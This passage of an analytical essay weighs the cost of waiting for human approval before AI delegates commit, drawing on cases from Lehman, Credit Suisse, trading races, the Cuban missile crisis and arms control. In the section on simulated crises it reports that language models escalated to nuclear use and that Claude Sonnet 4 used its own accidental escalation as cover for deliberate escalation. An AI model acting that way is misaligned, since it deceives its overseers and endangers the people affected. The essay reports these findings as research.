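The landlord loses something only if she refuses, which happens in 4 cases out of 100, since 5 deals in 100 are bad and she catches four-fifths of them. Suppose a refusal at six leaves his flat empty for a while and costs him 200. His average loss from waiting is then 8, so any fee between 8 and 18.6 leaves both of them better off. But if there is also a one-in-ten chance that someone will offer him 150 more during the day, waiting costs him roughly another 15. His average loss is then about 23, which is above 18.6, so no fee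 suits both.

Time is worth more when a bad deal would do more damage. If a bad deal would cost the nurse 3,000, she would never sign without reading, and she should pay at most about 13 to hold the flat for eight hours, or 49 for two days.

The timing of the fee affects her decision. If she pays 15 in advance, the money is gone whatever she decides, so it shouldn't influence her. If she instead owed a *break fee*, which a party pays only for pulling out, it would have to be 375 to bring the landlord the same 15 on average, because she refuses so rarely. She would then do better to approve any deal that would lose her less than 375, so the fee would give her time to check the deal but discourage her from acting on what she finds.

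A break fee that the landlord pays if he withdraws has no such effect on her. If he owes her 90 for letting the flat to someone else, she is as well off on average as if he had kept it for her. He will withdraw only if another tenant offers enough to cover the 90.

Asking for more time can also help her judge whether the deadline is real. A landlord with no other interested tenant has little reason to charge much for an extra afternoon. If he refuses to extend the offer at any reasonable price, he may have somebody else waiting, or he may not want her to see what other flats cost.

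## What is lost when markets move before approval arrives?

A landlord can agree to hold a flat until the evening, but when a deal depends on what thousands of strangers do next, there is nobody to ask for more time. In September 2008, the British bank Barclays tried to buy the American investment bank Lehman Brothers over a weekend and had no time to ask its own shareholders to approve the purchase.

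### The Lehman weekend

By Thursday 11 September, Lehman's trading partners were pulling back, and the firm would soon be unable to pay its debts. The next morning, Barclays' chief executive, John Varley, told the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, that his bank might bid. Paulson replied that any buyer would have to bid by the end of the weekend. That evening, American officials gathered the heads of the big Wall Street firms at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and asked them to finance the assets that no buyer would want. On Saturday, the other possible buyer, Bank of America, turned to Merrill Lynch instead. By Sunday, the Wall Street firms had agreed to finance about $30 billion of Lehman's assets.

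The Lehman deal still needed a guarantee of Lehman's trades. Months can pass between the signing of a merger and its closing, and a shareholder vote or a regulator can stop it in that time. Baxter (2010) explained in *Too Big to Fail*, his testimony as the New York Fed's general counsel, that anyone who kept trading with Lehman during that period would lose money if the merger failed. They would therefore have stopped trading on Monday, even if Lehman had signed a merger on Sunday. When JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy Bear Stearns, another failing investment bank, in March 2008, it guaranteed Bear's trades until the merger closed in June, and Bear's trading partners stayed.

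The New York Fed wanted the same guarantee from Barclays, and Barclays had planned to provide it. Varley described the problem in *Long island* (2008), an email he sent to a colleague late on Saturday 13 September. Its title seems to be a code name for Lehman. The UK listing authority, which sets the rules for companies on the London stock market, thought the guarantee needed shareholder consent. "Clearly we can't get that by tomorrow evening," Varley wrote. He saw no way round this unless the US government gave the guarantee, and Paulson thought it couldn't.

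The guarantee was meant to cover the period before Barclays' merger was approved, but the guarantee also needed approval. According to a reconstruction in the Taipei Times, a vote would have taken more than a month. Faster negotiators would have made no difference, because the bankers had finished most of their work in two days.

The rule had a purpose. According to the FCIC's *September 2008*, part of the official American inquiry into the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) objected that the guarantee might be unlimited and would last for an undefined time. It would also have bound Barclays even if the purchase failed, so shareholders could have voted the merger down a month later and Barclays would still have owed Lehman's trading partners whatever the guarantee had cost by then.

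On Sunday, Timothy Geithner, the head of the New York Fed, asked the FSA's chairman to waive the vote. The chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made the same request later that day, according to Channel 4 News' *Did US authorities try to palm off Lehman's to Britain?* The FSA answered that there was no precedent for a waiver and that the New York Fed should give the guarantee instead. Baxter replies that the Fed could lend only against collateral, and Lehman didn't have enough. He adds that a public guarantee would have given Barclays the gains from any recovery at Lehman and left taxpayers with the losses.

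At about 9:45 on Sunday morning in New York, Paulson told Lehman's president, "Deal's off." One of the bankers present told CNNMoney's *A flag on the play* (2008) that the terms had been ready and the deal was "doable". Lehman filed for bankruptcy early Monday.

### Did the vote stop the deal?

British officials also disliked the deal itself. Sir John Gieve, then deputy governor of the Bank of England, told the Taipei Times that he "thought the idea was crackers". Alistair Darling, the finance minister, said two years later that he had vetoed it because British taxpayers would have had to rescue Barclays if Lehman had dragged it down. Baxter told the FCIC that he thought their discomfort was the real reason Barclays couldn't give the guarantee.

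Varley's email is evidence against the idea that the vote was only an excuse. He wrote it privately before the deal failed, and he described a problem that had surfaced that afternoon, after the board had discussed the guarantee. But the FSA told the court-appointed examiner of Lehman's bankruptcy that neither it nor Barclays' board could approve any deal that required the guarantee. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, quotes that account, and the FSA had an interest in showing that Barclays agreed with it. Darling is also a difficult witness, since he said in 2009 that nobody had ever presented him with a deal.

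The shareholder rule was probably enough to stop the deal that weekend, and the British authorities would probably have stopped it anyway. The case shows that approval can take too long to meet a market's deadline, but it is weak evidence that Lehman would have survived without the vote requirement.

Barclays' shareholders did well out of the first deal's failure, because a better deal without the open-ended guarantee replaced it within days. On Sunday evening, a Lehman executive called to ask whether Barclays would bid for parts of the firm out of bankruptcy. By Tuesday, Barclays had offered to buy most of the assets of Lehman's American brokerage, and on Wednesday it announced the purchase. According to Euromoney's *Barclays* timeline, the bank's investment arm reported a profit of £907 million for the first quarter of 2009, up 361%, which Barclays attributed largely to the Lehman business.

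The lapse hurt other people. Lehman's London arm went into administration, a British form of insolvency, and sent its employees home without pay. Its clients' positions were frozen while prices moved. Money market funds that had lent to Lehman lost money, investors rushed to withdraw cash from such funds, and companies such as General Motors found it harder to borrow. Not all of this was due to the missing deal, though. In Channel 4 News' *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers*, Varley and Darling both said that much of the crisis would have happened anyway, and both had reasons to think so.

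The people whose approval the rule required were therefore not the ones who lost most from the delay. In the earlier example where no deal meant a strike or a war, signing at once was better than waiting. If that harm falls on other people instead, the party that approves the deal gains an average of 52 by waiting and loses 55 by signing at once, so it has no reason to hurry.

Outsiders can also suffer from a bad deal. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so a ruined Barclays would have passed part of its losses to British taxpayers, who had no vote either. Darling could speak for the taxpayers, but nobody with a say in London spoke for the American companies that needed to borrow the following week. Requiring an AI delegate to ask its principal before signing protects the principal, but it doesn't help third parties who would be hurt by signing or by not signing.

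### A rescue without a vote

In March 2023, Switzerland faced a similar weekend and used an emergency ordinance to let a bank merger go ahead without approval from either bank's shareholders. On the 15th, a journalist asked the chairman of Credit Suisse's largest shareholder whether he would put more money into the bank, and he answered "absolutely not". Customers then withdrew more than 10 billion francs a day for three business days, despite a large injection of central bank money, as a lawyer recalls in Bilanz's *Wie das CS-Debakel juristisch bewertet wird* (2026). On Sunday the 19th, the government announced that UBS, the country's largest bank, would take over Credit Suisse.

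The state also gave financial support of a kind that American and British officials had refused Lehman. It promised UBS up to 9 billion francs to cover losses and set up a public backstop of up to 100 billion francs to keep the bank supplied with cash. Credit Suisse had borrowed 168 billion francs in emergency liquidity by the end of March, all of which it later repaid. Skipping the vote therefore doesn't fully explain the rescue's success, because without public money a run might still have started the day after the merger was signed.

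Credit Suisse's shareholders received one UBS share for every 22.48 of their own. Bluewin's *Reprise de CS par UBS* (2026) puts that at 0.76 francs a share, compared with a closing price of 1.86 francs two days earlier. The shareholders lost the right to refuse the deal, but they could still challenge the price in court, and some sued in Zurich. Article 105 of the Swiss Merger Act lets a court order a payment if a merger has not adequately protected shareholders' rights.

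That case is still running. In February 2026, the Commercial Court let the claimants read UBS's files, including its own valuations of Credit Suisse, but only on the court's premises. It also appointed two professors to value Credit Suisse as a going concern on 19 March 2023. By April, the professors were asking for more documents, and UBS's chief executive had confirmed that UBS made its offer on incomplete information, according to finanzen.at's *UBS lässt Akten im Verfahren* (2026). The lawyer writing in Bilanz thinks the valuation should be only one consideration among many, because a bank that may not open on Monday is hard to value.

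Other claims have had mixed results:

| Who sued | What they contested | Position in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claimants seeking damages from the state | The use of emergency powers | Switzerland's top court dismissed another such claim and upheld the powers |
| Holders of AT1 bonds, a risky kind of debt meant to absorb losses | The regulator's write-off of about $17.3 billion of bonds | A Swiss court annulled the write-off in October 2025; the regulator and UBS have appealed |
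| A group of AT1 holders in the United States | The same write-off | An appeals court rejected the claim in July 2026 because Switzerland has immunity |
| Former Credit Suisse managers | The cancellation of bonuses | They lost at Switzerland's top court in September 2026 |

Feller and Frey (2026) discuss the emergency powers in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*. SRF's *Credit-Suisse-Notübernahme* reports the details of the bond cases and an arbitration claim by Japanese investors. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at* covers the bonuses. The judges decided the managers' case on the ground that a bank propped up by public money should not be paying such bonuses, not on the speed of the intervention.

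The Swiss approach replaced prior approval with a right to claim compensation afterwards. This works best when money can repair the harm and a court can work out how much is due. Three and a half years later, the Zurich court still has not set an amount. The approach also gave little protection to the shareholders of UBS, the buyer, who were the Swiss counterparts of Barclays' shareholders. They took on a failing bank without a vote and on incomplete information, and a claim that the price was too low would not help them.

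### Races that no person can follow

The bankers had a weekend, when most markets were closed. On an open stock exchange, a price can go out of date and someone can profit from it in less time than it takes to blink.

Suppose a trading firm called a market maker offers to buy a share for $10.00 and sell it for $10.01. Then the price of a closely related contract jumps on another exchange, and the share is now worth $10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, but at the same moment nine other firms send messages to buy at $10.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If all ten firms are equally fast, another firm buys the share before the market maker can cancel nine times out of ten. The market maker protects itself by setting its two prices further apart, and ordinary investors pay for that every time they trade.

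*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, compares a contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades in Chicago with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. When one price moved, a fast trader could profit from the gap before the other followed. The median gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed. Firms spent more and more competing for that profit, including about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two cities that cut the round trip by about 3 thousandths of a second.

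In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured how large the race is. Exchanges normally publish only successful trades, so the published data leave out the losers. The study used the full record of messages sent to the London Stock Exchange, including failed ones. In the shares of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, it found about one race a minute for each share. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. They made up about a fifth of all trading, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

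An average race between traders was worth about half of the smallest step by which the price can move. Together, these races cost roughly half a cent for every $100 traded, or around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from 2015 London data, so it indicates the scale more than the current size.

Trading firms have never tried to have a person approve each of these trades. People set limits in advance on prices, positions and losses, and the programs trade within them. An AI delegate in such a market would have to work the same way. The break-even time worked out earlier, 8.7 hours for one illustrative deal, would be shorter here than the time it takes to read a sentence.

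### Making everybody wait

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed changing how exchanges match orders rather than making anyone faster. In their *frequent batch auctions*, an exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price.

With auctions every tenth of a second, a firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals gains from its speed only if news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction. That window is a thousandth of the time between auctions. When several firms all see that the share is worth $10.05, they also have to outbid one another for it, which pushes the price towards $10.05. The market maker then loses little even if it didn't cancel its offer in time.

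Few stock exchanges match orders at set intervals instead of continuously. Taiwan's exchange matched them every five seconds until 2020, when it moved to continuous trading. Exchanges also sell the fast connections that firms use to compete on speed, which gives them a reason to keep continuous trading.

A *trading halt* makes everyone wait longer. On American stock exchanges, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in one day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped the market four times in March 2020. A much shorter halt seems to have helped during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes for no obvious reason. An automatic rule paused trading in the main index contract in Chicago for five seconds, and its price started to recover soon afterwards. The pause was too short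 for a committee to meet, but it gave buyers time to notice the low price.

Trading halts can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent, because traders who expect one want to sell before it starts. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted trading after a 5% fall and closed the market early after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached both limits within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the rule, which had been in force for four trading days.

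A delay that falls on one party alone is far more expensive. Suppose ten tenants' agents want the same flat and use the numbers from the earlier example, in which a deal is worth 70 on average if the agent signs at once and 90 if the tenant has time to read it. The landlord takes the first tenant who can sign, choosing at random if several are ready together. The nurse's average result then depends on what the other nine do:

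| | The other nine wait for approval | The other nine sign at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse waits | 9 | 0 |
| The nurse's agent signs at once | 70 | 7 |

If everyone waits until the evening, each tenant has one chance in ten of a deal worth 90, or 9 on average. If only the nurse waits, she gets nothing. Whatever the others do, she does better if her agent signs at once. The same is true for every tenant, so all ten sign at once and end up with 7 instead of 9. A rule that made all ten wait would leave every tenant better off and delay the landlord by only an afternoon.

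When Lehman's London arm went into administration, some of its clients could not trade while the rest of the market could. A trading halt would have stopped those clients too, but it would also have stopped the people selling against them.

Rescuers of banks work on weekends because markets are closed and nobody can sell until Monday. Barclays' shareholders needed more than a month to vote, and the weekend lasted two days. Closing the markets for a month would have kept investors from racing to sell before the vote, but it would also have left companies and savers without cash they needed, which was the harm the rescue was meant to prevent.

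A market for flats could work with a much longer pause than a stock exchange could. If a marketplace for AI agents collected offers all day and matched them at nine in the evening, replying first would no longer give a business the advantage it had in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market. The nurse would have time to read the terms after her shift. There seems to be no published test of such a daily auction with AI agents and the people they represent.

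Whoever sets a common delay also needs the power to enforce it. An exchange can refuse to process orders, but a landlord who dislikes the nine o'clock rule can let his flat elsewhere, and rivals who agree to a standstill have no one to enforce it.

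## Does slow approval make a crisis more dangerous or less?

A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no higher authority can halt two armies at war. Suppose AI delegates drafted a ceasefire in ten minutes and the two governments took two days to approve it. People would die in those two days whom faster approval would have saved. But if a delegate had proposed striking first, most people would be glad that somebody had two days to think about it.

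### The case for speed and the case for time

The argument for faster approval starts with the harm that builds up during the wait. A government that takes until Thursday to approve a ceasefire loses soldiers on Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas a nurse who loses a flat while waiting for approval is no worse off than she was that morning. Slow messages also cause confusion. If a letter takes half a day to arrive, its sender may have changed position before the other side answers, and the reply then addresses a proposal that is no longer on offer. Events during the wait can also make terms unacceptable. If a pilot strays over the border or a gunner fires without orders, leaders who would have accepted an offer at breakfast may be unable to accept it by dinner. If all of this is true, every hour cut from the exchange makes it likelier that an offer to stand down arrives while both sides can still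 accept it.

The argument for taking time rests on the claim that leaders' first response to a threat is often more violent than the one they would choose after discussing it. With a few days, they learn more about what the other side has done, hear from advisers who disagree, and think of options between attacking and giving in. The argument also holds only if the situation doesn't get much worse in the meantime.

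That last premise conflicts with the argument for speed, which depends on things getting worse during a delay. The premise is more plausible before the shooting starts than after. The argument for speed is also usually about accepting an offer to stop, while the argument for delay is mostly about ordering an attack. A procedure that delays both decisions equally will probably be wrong for one of them.

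### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban Missile Crisis poses a problem for both arguments. American spy planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers argued in secret for six days. Many of them wanted to bomb the sites at first, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade. Six more days of threats and letters followed before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

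Slow communication made the second week of the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. *Hotline established between Washington and Moscow*, an article from the History channel, describes an exchange "plagued by delays" because officials had to encrypt each message and send it by telegraph or radio. On 27 October, a second and harsher letter from Khrushchev reached Washington before Kennedy had answered the previous one. That day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American plane without Moscow's permission.

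Proposals for a direct link between the two capitals went back to 1954, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, but it took the crisis to get one built. In the *Memorandum of Understanding*, signed in Geneva on 20 June 1963 and published online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), each government promised to keep the link working on its own territory and to ensure "prompt delivery to its head of government" of the other's messages. Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". The link ran between teletype machines, which print typed messages, and not the "red phone" of popular memory, because no such telephone line was available, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013).

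Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and one of his closest advisers, wrote of the first week that if the president and his advisers had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". He was defending decisions he had helped make, and nobody can rerun the crisis with a shorter deadline. Still, his account fits the advisers' shift from favoring an air strike to favoring a blockade.

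Both lessons can be right, because the decision-makers learned while the advisers argued but not while clerks decoded a letter. Fisher's condition for waiting to have value is that decision-makers learn from it, and the decoding delay fails that condition. The hotline made messages arrive faster without obliging anyone to answer within minutes.

American officials also expected the hotline to cut into some of the thinking time. According to FAS's *Hotline*, a background page on the agreement, they wanted to reserve it for crises moving too fast for "normal consultative procedures".

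Kennedy's six-day delay also did unusually little harm. The Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, so it was not reacting to the discovery, although its crews kept building. A government reviewing terms that its delegate has just negotiated rarely has that advantage, because the other side knows the terms and is waiting for an answer.

### The same crisis in 31 hours

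*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, describes a scenario in which the discoveries of the century after 1925 all arrived within ten years and political events sped up with them. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. On a Soviet submarine, the officer Vasili Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to talk his captain, who wrongly believed that war had begun, out of launching a nuclear torpedo.

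The submarine case supports both sides of the dispute. A quick message from Moscow would have corrected the captain's mistake, but without one, the time spent arguing kept him from acting on it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if everything sped up tenfold, including people, nothing would change except the dates. Problems arise when technology speeds up and people do not. To illustrate this, they imagine events keeping their normal pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would then contain about 22 waking hours, fewer than the 24 that Robert Kennedy thought would have been too few.

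The thought experiment shows how a shorter crisis would affect its leaders, but not that crises will get shorter. The pace of the 1962 crisis depended largely on how fast ships crossed the Atlantic and crews poured concrete, and AI delegates that write letters in seconds would not have made the ships any faster. A crisis of cyberattacks or drone strikes does not have these delays.

### Escalation at machine speed

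Researchers who study autonomous weapons have worried for years that faster decisions could make a crisis more dangerous, and *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises their main arguments. Paul Scharre warns of the danger of algorithms acting faster than people can deliberate. James Johnson argues that shorter decision times and machines whose reasoning nobody can inspect could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear rivals from attacking each other.

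Automated responses can start a war without malice or very clever machines. Suppose two countries each program their border drones to return fire, and to strike the other side's launch sites if they lose five drones within a minute. Either rule might look reasonable to the officers who approved it. Then a faulty sensor on one side reports an attack, and a drone fires. The other side's drones fire back, each side loses more than five drones within a minute, and missiles hit the launch sites before any officer has time to deal with the faulty sensor.

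People could prevent this by approving each shot, but the side that waits for approval would lose its drones to the side that doesn't. The ten tenants faced the same problem, because each did better by letting the agent sign immediately.

A government might also have a reason to remove human approval on purpose. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that people may find a nuclear threat more credible when it is backed by an automated system, because leaders then have less control over whether to carry it out and are less able to back down.

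*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The fear of machine-speed war rests on theory and analogy, since there is no publicly known case of autonomous weapons starting a war by reacting to each other.

### What language models do in simulated crises

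Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both leaders simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the software occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the player whose action was changed knew.

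At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for a battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took any nuclear step, including a threat, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

In 12 of the games, the scenario set a time limit, and GPT-5.2 played very differently in those:

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
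| --- | --- | --- |
| Games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Highest step it reached, median (1,000 is full nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |

This only partly supports Robert Kennedy's point. He was talking about having little time to think, but GPT-5.2 went through the same three stages of reasoning on every turn in both kinds of game. The deadline instead meant that the game would end on a known turn, and a player who was behind by then would lose. Payne also notes that the deadline games had their own scenarios, so the stories may explain some of the difference. Any fixed date in a crisis is still a worry, because half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the limit.

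The simulated accidents also suggest a limit to hotlines. A fast channel lets a leader explain a mistake but doesn't give them a reason to, and in the simulations Claude Sonnet 4 repeatedly treated its own accidental escalation as useful cover for a deliberate one.

Jensen and colleagues treated the models as advisers instead of leaders. They wrote 151 nuclear-policy scenarios and put them to eight models, asking each version of each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear option in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2%.

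GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, and repetition explains some of the gap between its results. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% risk on each turn becomes a 28% risk over 16 turns. But GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 64% of its games in that study, so the rest of the gap probably comes from facing an opponent that also escalates, in a game that must have a winner.

Jensen and colleagues also found that all five answers to the same question agreed in only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. An official who asks once and passes the answer up the chain would not see this inconsistency. Asking five times takes a few minutes, so even a very short approval window leaves time for this check.

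That study had no human comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues gave six models the same briefings and choices that groups of MBA students in the United States had received in four crisis exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision offered three to six options, so guessing would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round. The students' choices are not a standard of good judgment, so the low agreement does not show that the models chose badly.

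Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models' explanations focused on stability, coordination and reducing risk. A minister who read the explanation and skimmed the action might not notice how much more severe the advice had become.

The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, and later ones may behave differently in ways that would be hard to know in advance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, argues that there is currently no method of verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation in military use. None of the three studies included a person who had to approve the model's proposals, so they provide little evidence of how much a reviewer would catch. There seems to be no public record of an AI system mediating a live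 military crisis.

### Quick to stop, slow to start

If delaying a ceasefire is mostly harmful and delaying an attack is mostly useful, the obvious rule is to let steps that calm a crisis begin before anyone has approved them, provided that the parties can undo them. Steps that raise the stakes would wait for approval.

An invented example shows how strong the case for an immediate halt can be. Suppose a country loses 10 units for every hour a war continues, and its government needs eight hours to approve a halt that the delegates have agreed. There is a one-in-twenty chance that the enemy is bluffing and will use the halt to gain ground. Stopping at once saves 80 units if the enemy is sincere, or 76 on average given the chance of a bluff. Even if the review would expose every bluff, stopping at once is better on average unless a bluff would cause a loss of at least 1,520 units. If the review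 would expose none, waiting adds a loss of 80 units and leaves the risk unchanged.

India and Pakistan quickly halted their fighting in May 2025, after four days of attacking each other with missiles, drones and aircraft. At 15:35 Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart. They agreed to stop all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea 85 minutes later, at 17:00. They would talk again two days later. India's foreign secretary announced the agreement in remarks carried by Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

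The two officers reached the understanding without a prior political settlement, and none followed soon after. An Indian minister later told parliament that they had reached it directly and that the countries had signed no bilateral agreement since, according to The Northlines, an Indian newspaper.

The officers did not act ahead of their governments, though. The Week's *At no stage in conversation with US was there any linkage* (2025) reports that, according to India's foreign minister, other countries had called that day to say Pakistan was ready to stop, and India had insisted on receiving the request through the military channel. So India's leaders had decided what they would accept before the officers' call. Accounts differ on how much diplomacy lay behind it. South Asian Herald reports that President Trump and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, credited American intervention, and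 that Rubio described 48 hours of talks with senior officials on both sides. India's account gives the United States no role in the decision.

The leaders could approve this halt in advance because it required so little. Both sides would stop at the same moment, and under the announced terms neither had to give up a position, so either could have started again within minutes. A government could give an AI delegate an equally narrow permission, such as accepting a mutual halt at a stated hour with all forces staying where they are. That would be safer than telling it to accept anything that calms the situation, which would let the delegate decide what counts as calming. Nobody appears to have tested either approach.

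### When stopping is not safe

A pause can harm one side far more than the other. On 24 October 1962, the head of the United Nations, U Thant, proposed that the Soviet Union stop shipping arms to Cuba and the United States suspend its blockade for two or three weeks while they talked. Khrushchev accepted, but Kennedy did not, because Soviet crews could have used those weeks to finish the missiles that had already arrived. The Americans could have resumed the blockade afterwards, but that would not have undone the work on the missiles, so in practice the proposal was reversible only for Moscow.

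Withdrawals have the same problem, because a unit that leaves a hilltop may have to fight its way back up, whereas a unit that stays there and holds its fire can start firing again. If the agreement in the example above required a withdrawal, the loss from a bluff could easily exceed 1,520. The government would then do better to wait if its review had a good chance of exposing the bluff, for instance through satellite pictures showing whether enemy units are moving too.

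Repeated restraint can also encourage an opponent to push harder. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline because it kept signalling restraint and then acting on it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. Restraint worked tolerably when both players showed it. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one slowly lost territory throughout.

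The other half of the rule, requiring approval to resume firing, is also risky. If approval takes two days, the enemy can break the halt and face no response for two days. India did not accept that risk in May 2025. Within hours of the halt, its foreign secretary accused Pakistan of "repeated violations", and India said that its forces would respond strongly, according to Northeast Herald's *India warns Pakistan after ceasefire violations, says armed forces will respond strongly* (2025). If a halt can start without approval, commanders probably need permission to return fire without approval too. Somebody then has to judge within minutes whether a shot was an attack or a mistake, and a country that leaves that judgment to software faces the same problem as in the example of the drones and the faulty sensor.

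## Does a pause for approval invite the other side to race ahead?

Soldiers can hear whether a ceasefire is holding, but it is harder to tell whether a rival has stopped building something. Suppose the AI delegates of two countries agree in an hour that neither country will add to its stock of a new kind of missile, and both governments then take two months to review the text. The limit is not binding during that time, so each government can keep its factories running and may suspect the other of doing the same.

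The nurse risked losing the flat by six o'clock. Here the deal may still be available after the wait but be worth much less, because the parties have used up what it was meant to protect.

### A race during the review

Suppose a side gains 2 units a day by racing, and its rival loses 5. All numbers in this example are invented. The table shows what one side gains or loses each day.

| | The rival holds still | The rival races |
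| --- | --- | --- |
| This side holds still | 0 | −5 |
| This side races | 2 | −3 |

Each side does better by 2 if it races, whatever its rival does, just as each of the ten tenants did better by signing at once. So both sides race, and each loses 3 a day.

Suppose also that the limit would be worth 100 to each side if it started at once, and that neither side can recover lost ground. The limit is then worth 70 after ten days of review and almost nothing after 33. If the parties could later undo half of the damage, the limit would keep some value for about 67 days.

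A steady daily loss also limits how long a review can take and still be worthwhile. In the earlier example where a bad deal loses 500, the review added 20 to the average result if the deal was certain to survive. A loss of 3 a day cancels that gain in about a week, and few parliaments approve agreements that quickly.

The sides race during negotiations as well as during the review. An AI delegate that settles the text in an hour instead of a year prevents a lot of damage, even if the review takes as long as before. Most of the remaining loss then occurs during the review.

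### A promise to hold still

The two sides could promise not to race until both have answered. If both keep this *standstill*, the governments can take their time. But each side still has a reason to cheat, because it gains 2 for every day it secretly keeps racing.

Let *d* be the number of days before the rival notices, and *q* the chance that the discovery ends the deal. A cheat who loses the deal loses the 100 that the limit was worth. Keeping the promise is the better choice if

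2 × *d* < *q* × 100

With *q* = 0.5, the cheat loses 50 on average, so *d* must be under 25 days.

The length of the review does not appear in this condition. If satellite photographs reveal a breach within a week, a cheat gains at most 14, and cheating is no more worthwhile in a year-long review than in a month-long one. If a breach takes three months to show, a cheat can gain 180 during a long review, which is more than it would lose even if discovery always ended the deal. A ten-day review caps the gain at 20, but if nobody checks for earlier breaches once the limit is in force, *q* is zero and cheating is worthwhile however short the review is. How soon each side would notice a breach therefore matters more than how long approval takes.

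Approval also has to be a real choice, which weakens the standstill. If there is only an even chance that both governments will approve the limit, a side that cheats risks losing something it might not have received anyway. The table shows how quickly the rival has to notice a breach for honesty to be the better choice.

| Chance that discovery ends the deal | Approval is certain | Approval has an even chance |
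| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 50 days | 25 days |
| 50% | 25 days | 12.5 days |
| 10% | 5 days | 2.5 days |

The bottom row may be the most realistic. A government that discovers a breach on the fifth day would still benefit from the limit, and it can punish the cheat only by giving that limit up. It may well complain and approve the text anyway, and a rival that expects this has little to fear from cheating. A standstill would be easier to enforce if it let the injured side build as much as the cheat had built, because the injured side would be willing to carry out that punishment.

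The condition covers only whether a side gains by cheating. If a side cheats anyway and the rival notices after 20 days, the rival has already lost 100, which is everything it hoped to gain from the limit and more than the 60 it would have lost in an open race. An honest party can therefore do worse under a standstill that nobody can check than with no standstill.

### Rushes before a limit starts

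Governments often announce a marine reserve long before they ban fishing in it, so researchers can see whether people rush to fish there before the ban. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2018) used satellite records of fishing activity to study the Phoenix Islands Protected Area in the central Pacific, which closed to fishing on 1 January 2015. The area is roughly the size of California, according to the team's emLab article of the same name.

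McDermott and colleagues found that fishers more than doubled their effort in an area once it had been earmarked for protection. The extra fishing equalled a year and a half of the fishing that the ban would prevent, according to the abstract reproduced by TABLE, a platform for debate about food. If other announcements had the same effect, the share of overfished fisheries worldwide could rise temporarily from 65% to 72%. The rise would be temporary because fish breed, so such a rush delays a reserve's benefits without destroying them.

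In the University of Oregon's *Plans for marine reserves can spark overfishing, study finds*, McDermott says the fishers "act rationally in the face of well-intentioned but improperly designed policies". But *Unraveling the blue paradox*, a reply to the study, attributes the surge to a strong El Niño rather than the closure. El Niño is a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes where tuna gather. Fishing increased between 2014 and 2016 in several countries' waters and on the high seas, as expected if the tuna had moved. A rush to beat the closure should have increased fishing mainly inside the reserve.

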